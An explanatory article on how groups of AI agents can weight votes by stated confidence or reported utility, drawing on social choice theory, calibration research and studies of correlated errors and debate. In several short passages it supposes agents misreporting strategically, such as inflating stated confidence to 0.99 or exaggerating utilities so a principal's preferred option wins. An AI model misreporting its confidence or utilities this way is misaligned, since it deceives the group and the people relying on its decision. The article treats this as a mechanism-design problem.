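# Weighting AI Agents' Votes by Reported Utility or Confidence

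## Votes, utilities and confidence: the basic ideas

AI agents that work in groups often have to choose a single option, such as an answer to a question, a travel plan or a change to shared software. The simplest method is a vote in which every agent counts once. But a group can also ask each agent how much it cares about the outcome, or how sure it is of its answer, and give more weight to the votes of agents that report larger numbers. The problem of how to do this well is older than AI and belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes, preferences or judgments into a collective decision.

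Every setting has several agents, a list of options, a report from each agent, and a rule that picks an option for every possible combination of reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this rule an "aggregation rule". With two options, majority rule counts each vote for the first as +1 and each vote for the second as −1, then adds them up. The first option wins if the sum is positive, and the second wins if it is negative. Weighted majority rule multiplies each agent's vote by a number, called the agent's weight, before adding.

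Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four modest conditions. Unequal weights violate one of them, that the rule treats all voters alike. The case for unequal weights comes from a 2010 result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey. Define an agent's stake as the gap in utility between the option it prefers and the other one. If stakes differ, weighted majority rule maximizes total utility when weights are proportional to stakes, so one agent with a large stake can outvote two with small stakes. Setting these weights requires knowing the agents' stakes in a common unit.

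### Different aims, or different information

Whether it makes sense to ask about stakes depends on why the agents disagree. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. On the first, voters want different things, and the aim is to find the compromise that is best for them taken together. On the second, one option is in fact the best, each vote is a noisy estimate of which one it is, and the aim is to identify it from the votes.

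Groups of AI agents can have shared or conflicting aims. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed coordination protocol, defines a principal as the person, team or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. When all the agents answer to one principal, that principal can settle any dispute. When they answer to several, nobody has that authority, and the agents may have reasons to misreport. In one of the paper's examples, three agents plan a five-day family trip for three relatives. One relative wants to camp and another wants a boutique hotel, so more research would not resolve their disagreement. Agents that act for individual users are already on the market. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of bargaining among several parties, compares its "delegate" agents to products such as ChatGPT Agent, which act without asking the user for approval at each step.

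In the other kind of group, the agents share one aim but have different information. Suppose a user puts the same factual question to three language models and wants one answer. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on majority votes between two answers, applies here. If each of three agents is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, and this figure rises towards 100% as the group grows. Independence matters a great deal, because three copies of a model that always make the same mistakes are only as accurate as one. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that differ in skill and abstain when their confidence is low, which is a crude way of weighting votes by confidence.

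Many cases fall in between. Qian and his co-authors also describe two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents edit the same login code. Alice's agent looks for security flaws and Bob's for duplicated code. Presumably both engineers want software that works, so their disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether the merged code will break, and partly about priorities. The group needs to know which part it is voting on, because agents should report confidence when the question is factual and utility when it is about priorities.

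### What a utility number means

Decision theorists define utility through gambles. An agent that prefers option A to B and B to C might choose B for certain over a gamble that yields A with a 50% chance and C otherwise, but choose the gamble if the chance of A rises to 90%. At some chance in between, the agent is indifferent. If that chance is 70%, B has utility 0.7 on a scale where A has 1 and C has 0.

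The utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet four axioms, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not run in circles. If one gamble ranks between two others, the agent must be indifferent between it and some mixture of those two. Mixing a third gamble equally into two others must not change which of the two the agent prefers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses these axioms as tests for language models.

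The end points 1 and 0 were a free choice, though. Take any utility function *u*, any positive number *a* and any number *b*, and define a new function *v* = *a·u* + *b*. The expected value of *v* for a gamble with probabilities *p* is

Σ *p*(*a·u* + *b*) = *a*·Σ *p·u* + *b*,

because the probabilities sum to 1. Whichever gamble has the higher expected *u* therefore also has the higher expected *v*, and the two functions describe exactly the same preferences. In numbers: write the agent's utilities for A, B and C as (10, 7, 0), then multiply by 3 and add 5 to get (35, 26, 5). The 70% gamble is now worth 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 5 = 26, which is again the value of B. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, utility is "unique up to positive affine transformation", which means this stretching and shifting and nothing else.

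Stretching the scale preserves the ratios between gaps in utility. On either scale, the gap between C and B is seven thirds of the gap between B and A. The number 10 by itself tells us nothing about the agent's preferences, just as 20 degrees is mild in Celsius but freezing in Fahrenheit.

Language models roughly have utilities in this sense, larger models more so than small ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. As models grew, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Larger models had more similar utilities, which suggests that differences in aims between agents built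 on leading models come mostly from their users and instructions.

The fitting method does not supply a common unit either. It treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that a model picks *x* over *y* depends only on (μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²). Doubling all the means and standard deviations for one model therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

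Fitted utilities also don't measure how hard a model will work for something. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then promised the models that good work would bring about some outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. Excluding ties, blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome to the work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, judges preferred the result to work from the same prompt without the urging 76.8% of the time. So a language model's utility function summarizes its choices, and inferring motivation from it is risky.

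An agent that serves a user should report the user's utilities, but it may not know them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases in which a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases in which they do not. Such an agent can, without being dishonest, falsely report a firm preference for B over A when nothing its user has said settles the matter.

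### Confidence is a different quantity

People use "intensity" or "strength" for both confidence and utility, so the two are easy to confuse. An agent's confidence is its stated probability that its answer is correct. Every agent uses the same scale, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), so two agents that both state 0.8 are claiming the same chance of being correct.

This makes confidence much easier to combine. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) takes a weighted average of agents' probabilities. If one agent gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, equal weights produce 0.65 and 0.35. Each agent's probabilities sum to one, so the averages do too, and the inputs don't need rescaling.

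Confidence can also be checked. An agent is well calibrated if about 80 of every hundred answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. If only 55 are right, it is overconfident, and the group can discount the confidence it reports next time. This check requires questions whose correct answers eventually become known and a fixed method for measuring confidence. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) uses several methods: asking the agent directly, calculating confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and measuring how consistent its answers are. A model can be well calibrated by one method and poorly calibrated by another.

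Unlike confidence, utility has no common scale and no comparable check. One can also be high while the other is low. A travel agent program may be 95% sure that the Sunday train runs while its user does not care how the family gets there. Another may be unsure about the train but represent a user who cannot drive. If both programs are asked for "strength of opinion, 1 to 10", each answer could mean confidence or utility, and adding the answers could mix the two.

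### Three agents and three options

Return to the family trip, and let the options be three itineraries, A, B and C. The agents report these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 19 | 10 |

If each agent casts one vote for its favorite, A wins by two to one. If the group adds up the utilities, A wins again, by one unit. Moving from A to B would lower agent 1's utility by three units and agent 3's by six, and raise agent 2's by eight. Choosing A because of its higher total assumes that the nine units lost outweigh the eight gained. This is an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one agent gains more or less from a change than others lose.

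Multiplying agent 2's numbers by 1.5 gives (0, 12, 15). Agent 2 still ranks C first and A last, and is still indifferent between B and a gamble with an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of A, since 0.8 × 15 = 12. It would choose the same way between any gambles as before, so an observer could not tell the new numbers from the old by watching its choices. But the totals for A, B and C are now 20, 23 and 15, so B wins.

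Any factor above 1.125, not just 1.5, puts B ahead of A. Any factor above 5.5 makes C the winner, even though the other two agents both rank it last. With a factor of 6, for example, the totals are 20 for A, 59 for B and 60 for C. Any of the three options can therefore have the highest total, depending on the unit used for agent 2's utilities, and agent 2's preferences do not determine that unit.

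The choice of zero point, by contrast, doesn't affect which option wins. Adding 100 to all of agent 2's numbers raises every total by 100, so A still wins by one. Adding utilities across agents therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as "interpersonal unit comparability".

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob. The article adds that people very often seem able to make such comparisons anyway. Whether they really can is an old dispute. John Harsanyi's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, group choice follows a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights.

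Any rule that counts intensity therefore needs a way to set the unit and a way to prevent exaggeration. In the table, every agent's numbers run from 0 to 10 because whoever drew it up chose that range, not because of anything learned about the three relatives. Agent 2 gets 0 from A and 8 from B, so if the group just adds the numbers, agent 2 does better by writing 12 and 15 than by writing 8 and 10. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by a false report, whatever the others report, so plain addition is not strategy-proof.

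Answering one question may leave the other open. If the family agrees to state everything in euros, as the most each person would pay to get one itinerary instead of another, the reports share a unit, but agent 2 can still overstate the amount. Confidence reports already share a unit, and a record of past answers offers some protection against overstatement. A shared aim also helps, but it does not guarantee honest votes. An agent's vote matters only when it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the group's choice, and the way the others must have split for that to happen is itself evidence about the right answer. Game theorists showed in the 1990s that this evidence can give a voter who wants only the correct result a reason to vote against its own judgment.

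## Weighting language models' votes by their stated confidence

Confidence-weighted voting suits language models that share an aim. Each model gives an answer and states its confidence, as a probability or as a score from 0 to 10. A program turns each stated confidence into a weight, adds up the weights behind each answer, and returns the answer with the largest sum. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this rule in ReConcile, a 2023 system in which different models discuss a question and then vote. If model *i* gives answer *vᵢ* with confidence *cᵢ*, the score of an answer *y* is

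score(*y*) = Σ *w*(*cᵢ*), summed over the models with *vᵢ* = *y*.

The designer has to choose the function *w*. The simplest choice is *w*(*c*) = *c*, which adds the confidences as stated. The same procedure works with a single model that answers the question many times, with each answer counting as one vote.

### The best weight for independent agents

Plain addition is not the best choice, as a short derivation shows. Take a question with two possible answers, yes and no, that are equally likely beforehand. Agent *i* is right with probability *pᵢ*, and the agents' errors are independent. If the true answer is yes, the chance of seeing the actual votes is the product of *pᵢ* for every agent that voted yes and 1 − *pᵢ* for every agent that voted no. If the true answer is no, the two factors trade places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds in favor of yes, and taking logarithms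 turns the products into sums:

log odds of yes = Σ(yes voters) log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)) − Σ(no voters) log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)).

Yes is the more likely answer exactly when this number is positive. The best weight for each vote is therefore log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the agent's log-odds. An agent with *p* = 0.5 gets a weight of zero, because its vote is as likely to be wrong as right.

Suppose one agent votes yes with confidence 0.9 and two vote no with confidence 0.6 each. Under plain addition, no wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With natural log-odds weights, the first agent has 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each, so yes wins by 2.20 to 0.81. Yes is also the more likely answer when the probabilities are calculated directly. The chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is yes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no, so yes has an 80% chance of being correct. Plain addition can't let one agent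 outvote two on a yes-or-no question, because each agent's confidence in its preferred answer lies between 0.5 and 1. With log-odds weights, one agent at 0.9 outvotes up to five at 0.6.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to questions with *K* options. If the agents' errors are independent and every wrong option is equally likely, the most accurate rule of any kind weights each vote by log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)), which the paper calls Optimal Weight. With four options, the vote in the example above becomes much closer, 3.30 to 3.01, because two agents that err independently are less likely to choose the same wrong answer when there are three to choose from. If all agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the best rule is an ordinary majority vote.

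Log-odds weights are risky because they rise steeply near certainty. A confidence of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, 0.99 gets 4.60, 0.999 gets 6.91, and 1 gets an infinite weight unless the designer sets a cap. Suppose an agent that is right 60% of the time states 0.99 on a yes-or-no question, and three well-calibrated agents at 0.8 disagree with it. The three agents' weights add up to 4.16, so the overconfident agent wins with an answer that has a 2.3% chance of being correct. Adding the stated confidences instead would have favored the three agents by 2.40 to 0.99.

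Experiments on confidence-weighted voting generally assume that agents have no stake in the weight they receive. The models answer benchmark questions and gain nothing when their answer wins, so their overconfidence is unintentional. An agent whose user would profit from a particular answer might deliberately inflate its stated confidence to 0.99. This is a reason to reward agents for reporting their confidence accurately.

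### How much the weights have helped

The most direct test is small. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, took GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and sampled 16 outputs for each prompt in eight classification tasks. They counted the votes in three ways:

| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.1% |
| 3, 2 or 1 for "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain" | 75.3% |
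| The model's own score from 0 to 10 | 78.3% |

The finer scale worked better, presumably because it separates answers that would all count as "very confident" on the coarse one. The equal-weight prompts did not ask for confidence, so the change of prompt could explain part of the gain. It seems unlikely to explain much, since removing the confidence question did not change accuracy in the paper's experiments on other models. Zhang and colleagues call the test an illustration.

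A larger test found smaller gains. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from nine open-weight models on four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. They weighted each answer in proportion to exp(*c*/*T*), where *c* is the model's confidence in the answer and *T* is a number tuned on a tenth of the data. A very large *T* gives equal votes, and a very small one selects the answer with the highest confidence. Weighting mainly saved computation. When the models rated their answers from 0 to 100, ten weighted samples were on average as accurate as 14.4 unweighted ones, but with ten samples each, weighting raised accuracy by only 0.4% in relative terms.

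These averages include many questions on which the samples mostly agree and the weights make no difference. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that weighting audio-language models' answers by a measure of their internal certainty beat majority voting by 2.1 to 2.8 percentage points where disagreement was high, and by almost nothing where it was low.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* reports no clear benefit from showing voters confidence scores. Groups of Llama 3 agents discussed a question and voted on the final answers, with or without confidence scores for those answers. A control condition labeled every answer 100% confident. On four benchmarks, the differences were within one standard deviation. Voters could ignore the scores, which did not change the weight of any vote, so the experiment tests whether models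 use confidence that they are shown. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to do this, and to state calibrated scores themselves.

### Ranking answers without calibrated confidence

A weighted vote can still work when models are overconfident. If a model reports 0.99 confidence when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong, its numbers are far too high, but they still give right answers more weight. For the weighting to help, confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question.

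Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. It states a confidence of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. The model is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers to any given question receive the same weight, so the weighted vote is just a majority vote.

The same pattern appeared in real models. The table below compares four ways of measuring confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after a correction fitted to the data. The next column shows how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. The last column shows how many fewer samples a weighted vote of ten used than an equal-weight vote needed to reach the same accuracy.

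| Confidence method | Calibration error | Right answer ranked higher | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model rates its answer 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability the model gave to its own response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability the model gives to "1" when asked to rate 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated method was the least useful for voting, while the ranking column puts the methods in exactly the same order as their savings. The bottom two methods require access to the model's internal probabilities, which agents from different companies may not have.

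This defense of uncalibrated confidence is much stronger for one model sampled many times than for a group of different models. Suppose model A states a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong, while model B states 0.7 when right and 0.5 when wrong. Each model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. But when they disagree and B is right, A's wrong answer wins by 0.85 to 0.7. Zhang's and Taubenfeld's teams sampled one model at a time, so this problem could not arise in their votes.

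The evidence from mixed groups is less clear. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports that when two debating models disagreed, their raw confidence often did not indicate which was more likely to be right. Yet removing the calibration step did not consistently lower accuracy, and one of the two calibration methods tested was of doubtful value.

### Why the weights need validation data

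A designer needs validation data to check whether models state higher confidence in answers that are more likely to be correct, and whether a given confidence level means the same thing across models. This data consists of questions with known answers that resemble the ones the group will face.

The corrections can be large. Across 30 open models, Zhang and colleagues found an average calibration error of 0.287 for instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, and 0.191 for the base models they are built from. Scores also tended to cluster near the top of the scale. If an agent reports 9 or 10 for every answer, the group learns almost nothing about which ones to trust. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities. Two copies of the same model could therefore receive different weights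 just because their users write prompts differently.

Training also affects how useful a model's confidence is for weighting votes. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models with almost the same accuracy on single answers. The one trained to be clearly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones gained consistently more from weighted voting. A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how useful its confidence will be.

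*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) describes a voting rule that uses validation data. Two agents answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again, which produces four answers with four confidences. A curve fitted to validation questions converts each model's raw confidence into a more realistic probability. The method, called Weighted Stream Voting, then multiplies the log-odds of each probability by a learned weight and adds the result to the score of the corresponding answer. The weight reflects how far to trust that agent at that stage.

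One study tested six pairs of open models on each of five benchmarks, 30 pairs in all, and compared their results with those of the single agent that had done best on the validation data. Weighted Stream Voting with self-reported confidence raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 3.8 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and changed it by between −0.9 and +2.0 points on the other four benchmarks. Ordinary debate gained 4.4 points on MMLU but lost between 3.3 and 8.2 points on each of the others. Weighting did more to prevent the losses from debate than to improve on a good single model's accuracy.

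### Errors that agents share

Calibrating each agent separately does not stop a weighted vote from counting the same information twice. Suppose two agents are copies that always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, and a third, independent agent is right 80% of the time. All three state their confidence accurately. If votes on a yes-or-no question are weighted by log-odds, the copies outvote the third agent by 1.69 to 1.39, even though the second copy adds no information. The group should follow the third agent, because it is right 63% of the time when it disagrees with the copies.

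Different models' errors are far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Choosing models from different developers may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models with the same developer or base architecture. It also found more among accurate models, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on estimation problems and found that those from the same family did not share errors noticeably more than unrelated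 models did. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values.

Votes sampled from a single model are even more correlated. If every pair of votes has correlation *ρ*, then *N* votes are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives this formula and reports measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 within one model's samples. At 0.53, sixteen samples are worth 1.8 independent votes, and at 0.97 they are worth barely more than one.

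Debate creates further dependence, because agents copy each other. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of small models and found that agents adopted the majority's answer in up to 85.5% of cases. A vote taken afterwards counts the same reasons several times, and the agents' stated confidence may not reveal this. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), answers given after debate with confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, while those with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time. Weighting by log-odds would give each answer in the first group at least two and a half times the weight of one in the second.

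Elahi and colleagues estimated how much of the apparent evidence after debate is repetition. When two agents agree, the rule for independent agents adds their log-odds, so two confidences of 0.8 combine to 0.94. They multiplied the summed log-odds by a discount fitted to validation data. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. The median discount would lower the combined confidence in this example to 0.86. With two agents, a shared discount corrects the group's confidence without changing its answer, because it shrinks both sides equally. In a larger group, where some agents overlap more than others, the discounts would have to differ, as the example of the two copies shows.

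Repeated exchanges can also turn an early mistake into a confident consensus. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. In each round, an agent averaged its own verdict with its neighbors' verdicts, weighted by stated confidence. Agents with more neighbors agreed sooner but were more at risk of "wrong-but-sure" cascades. When all seven GPT-4o agents were connected, accuracy was 85% at the best setting, against 76% without weights. Confidence weighting doesn't account for the whole gain, because the weighted rule also controlled how much each agent relied on its own verdict. When agents gave their own verdicts no weight, accuracy fell to 74%, even with the confidence weights.

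### Weights from past performance

A group can weight agents by their past performance instead of their self-reports. *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this because stated confidence is often miscalibrated. Several models answer practice questions, and a committee of other models grades each answer from −100 to 100 with a margin of uncertainty. The average grades form a table of each model's reliability in each subject. For a new question, another model reads all the answers and the table, then writes a final answer. The weights are advice to that model, and no program adds them up.

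Roundtable Policy scored on average 13.0% higher than the nine single models on a set of science questions and 11.0% higher on writing scientific proposals. Compared with the best single model in each subject, it scored 1.4 to 6.2 points higher in eight of the nine subjects, but in biology it did worse than eight of the nine models. A confidence-weighted vote, run for comparison, improved on the single models by 3.7% on the science questions, less than the 5.0% from a simple majority vote. On the proposals, it improved on them by 2.8%, slightly more than the majority vote's 2.4%.

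The track record has to be long enough. After only one round of grading, Roundtable Policy did worse than the average single model. The results are also somewhat circular, because committees of language models produced both the track records and the final scores. Yao and colleagues repeated the scoring with four other grader models, and their system still came first on the science questions with each one.

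### Weights from agreement between models

Ai and colleagues show that when nobody has an answer key or the money to make one, the models' agreement with each other can stand in for it. For example, if three independent agents are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the first agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, while the other two agree with each other on only 52%. A program can calculate the three accuracies from these agreement rates alone, provided that every agent does better than chance, and then use the accuracies to calculate the log-odds weights.

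One of their methods, OW-L, fits accuracies to the observed patterns of agreement in this way. Another, Inverse Surprising Popularity, does not use accuracies. It adapts a rule for human crowds that picks the answer with more votes than people's own answers would predict. That rule did worse than majority voting among language models, so the researchers reversed it. For each agent, their version predicts how the others would have voted if that agent had given a different answer. It then picks the answer whose actual votes exceed this prediction by the most.

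Suppose two agents are always right, two guess at random, and the vote is tied two to two. The two reliable agents always agree, so if either had switched, the program would predict that the other would switch too. This lowers the predicted support for their answer to 1.67 votes and raises the predicted support for the other answer to 2.33. The correct answer wins because it has more votes than predicted. A third method, OW-I, provisionally treats the winners chosen by Inverse Surprising Popularity as correct and uses them to estimate each model's accuracy.

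With four strong models, OW-L raised accuracy over majority voting from 72.2% to 73.7% on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU. The best single model scored 91.0% on MMLU, but identifying that model requires an answer key. The gain was larger on MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer, with accuracy rising from 17.2% to 24.8%. Agreement patterns can therefore recover some, but not most, of the answers that majority voting misses because of shared errors.

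The method works less well when the models are too closely related. If the two agents at 60% in the earlier example were copies, they would agree on every question, and the same calculation would put their accuracy at 100% and the 90% agent's at only 58%. Real models are less alike than copies. When Ai and colleagues added a weaker model from each of the four families, OW-L still beat majority voting on MMLU, by 88.5% to 87.2%, but it did worse than with the four strong models alone. With correct weights and independent errors, extra voters can never make the group less accurate on average, because the rule can give a useless vote a weight of zero.

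## Adding reported utilities as they stand

When agents share an aim, their votes can be weighted by accuracy, but there is no correct answer against which to check how much a traveler wants to camp. When aims conflict, the group has to combine utilities instead. The simplest rule is to add the reported utilities as they stand and pick the option with the largest total. In the family's table, that is option A, by one unit.

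*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) applies this rule to a single AI agent that serves several principals. Each principal discounts later rewards at its own rate, and the agent looks for the strategy that maximizes the sum of the principals' expected payoffs. The paper points out that a plain sum can represent a weighted one, because a designer can multiply a principal's rewards by a weight before adding them.

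A plain sum of reported utilities contains weights even if nobody chose them. Suppose two principals each receive a reward of 1 at every step. One discounts each further step by 10%, so values the whole stream at 10. The other discounts by 1%, so values it at 100. If the agent adds these values, the second principal counts ten times as much in any decision about permanent changes.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

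The main argument for adding utilities at all, rather than combining them in some other way, is the theorem that John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its premises, which all concern rankings of gambles:

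- Each member's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking obeys them too.
- The group respects unanimity. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also finds it strictly better, the group does as well.

A group that meets these conditions must rank gambles by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with a positive weight for each member. It can't, for example, judge every gamble by how the worst-off member fares.

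*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that uses fruit and a coin. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has utility 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. On the group's scale, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts are worth 0. The task is to find *x*, the group's value for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

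Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that yields a banana with chance *a* and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he doesn't care which she receives, so the group must be indifferent too. Let *w* be the group's value for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* its value for giving Bob the banana and Ann the coconut. Giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut is then worth *a·w*. By the same reasoning, giving Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry is worth *s·v*.

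Now compare two coin flips. In one, heads brings an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, and tails brings two coconuts. In the other, heads brings the apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and tails brings a coconut for Ann and the strawberry for Bob. Ann has a 50% chance of her apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of his strawberry either way. Neither cares which coin flip takes place, so the group can't care either:

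0.5*x* = 0.5*a·w* + 0.5*s·v*, and therefore *x* = *w·a* + *v·s*.

This proof assumes that the group can hand out any combination of fruit. A family can't send one relative on itinerary A and another on C, so this proof doesn't cover its choice. More general proofs of the theorem do cover shared outcomes, but the weights may then not be unique.

The theorem does rule out some choices. For example, a fourth itinerary, D, might give the three agents utilities of 5, 3 and 5. No other itinerary is better than D for everyone, because agent 2 prefers D to A, agent 3 prefers it to B, and agent 1 prefers it to C. But a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C gives them expected utilities of 6, 4 and 6, so all three prefer the lottery to D. At least one of A and C must therefore score higher than D, whatever positive weights the group uses and whatever units each agent reports in.

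### Doubts about the premises

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to requiring groups to follow expected utility theory. Suppose the weights make A and C equal. A coin flip between them is then worth the same as either, yet many people would think the coin flip fairer, because it gives everyone a chance. A group that prefers the coin flip for this reason breaks the second premise.

Differences of belief are a bigger problem for AI agents. Suppose one traveler wants to camp and is 90% sure of dry weather, while another wants a hotel and is 90% sure of rain. Both prefer a plan to camp if it is dry and take the hotel if it rains over tossing a coin. They agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather, so their agreement is a poor reason for the group to adopt the plan.

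The economist Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that when members' beliefs differ, a group generally cannot both respect unanimity and follow expected utility theory with beliefs of its own. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a planner can't give every member positive weight unless the members' predictions partly agree. The sensible approach is to pool the agents' probabilities, perhaps with confidence weights, and then apply everyone's utilities to the pooled forecast.

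### What the theorem leaves open

The proof puts almost no limit on *w* and *v*. They have to sum to 1, because two bananas are worth 1, but they could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.1. The group sets *w* greater than *v* exactly when it would rather give a single banana to Ann than to Bob. So the group has to decide for itself whose gain matters more, and the weights express that judgment.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, stress that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights, and that equal weights would be meaningless until someone defined what the utility scales measure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from a further principle, that it makes no difference which person has which level of well-being. But this principle applies only if one can already tell when two people are equally well off.

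Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose avoiding the comparison by averaging the members' choices instead of their utilities, which requires no common unit. If the three agents count equally, the family picks A with probability two thirds and C with probability one third. The drawback is that B, which two agents rate at 7 and 8 out of 10, never wins because it is nobody's favorite.

### Can anyone compare utilities?

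The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no scientific content, because nobody can measure the satisfaction in another person's mind. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that watching people's choices does not help either, as the example of agent 2's rescaled numbers showed.

Robbins was right as far as choices go, but it doesn't follow that comparisons are meaningless, and a group that has to pick an itinerary must usually do so before the question is settled. If the group meets Harsanyi's premises, its choices will fit some set of weights, so it will act as though it had compared its members' utilities. Harsanyi likened this to the way a rational person with poor evidence still acts as if every hypothesis had some probability. The analogy shows that the comparison is hard to avoid, though the group may still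 make it badly.

Harsanyi also thought people can make such comparisons reasonably well. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), an encyclopedia entry, he imagines having a spare concert ticket and asking which friend would enjoy the music most. To answer, he imagines being in each friend's circumstances with that friend's tastes. He writes person *i*'s utility in situation *A* as *V*(*Aᵢ*, *Rᵢ*), where *Aᵢ* stands for the person's resources and *Rᵢ* for the psychological traits that explain their tastes. The function *V* is the same for everyone. Harsanyi admits that we know little about *V* and will often misjudge it, but the possibility of error does not make these judgments meaningless.

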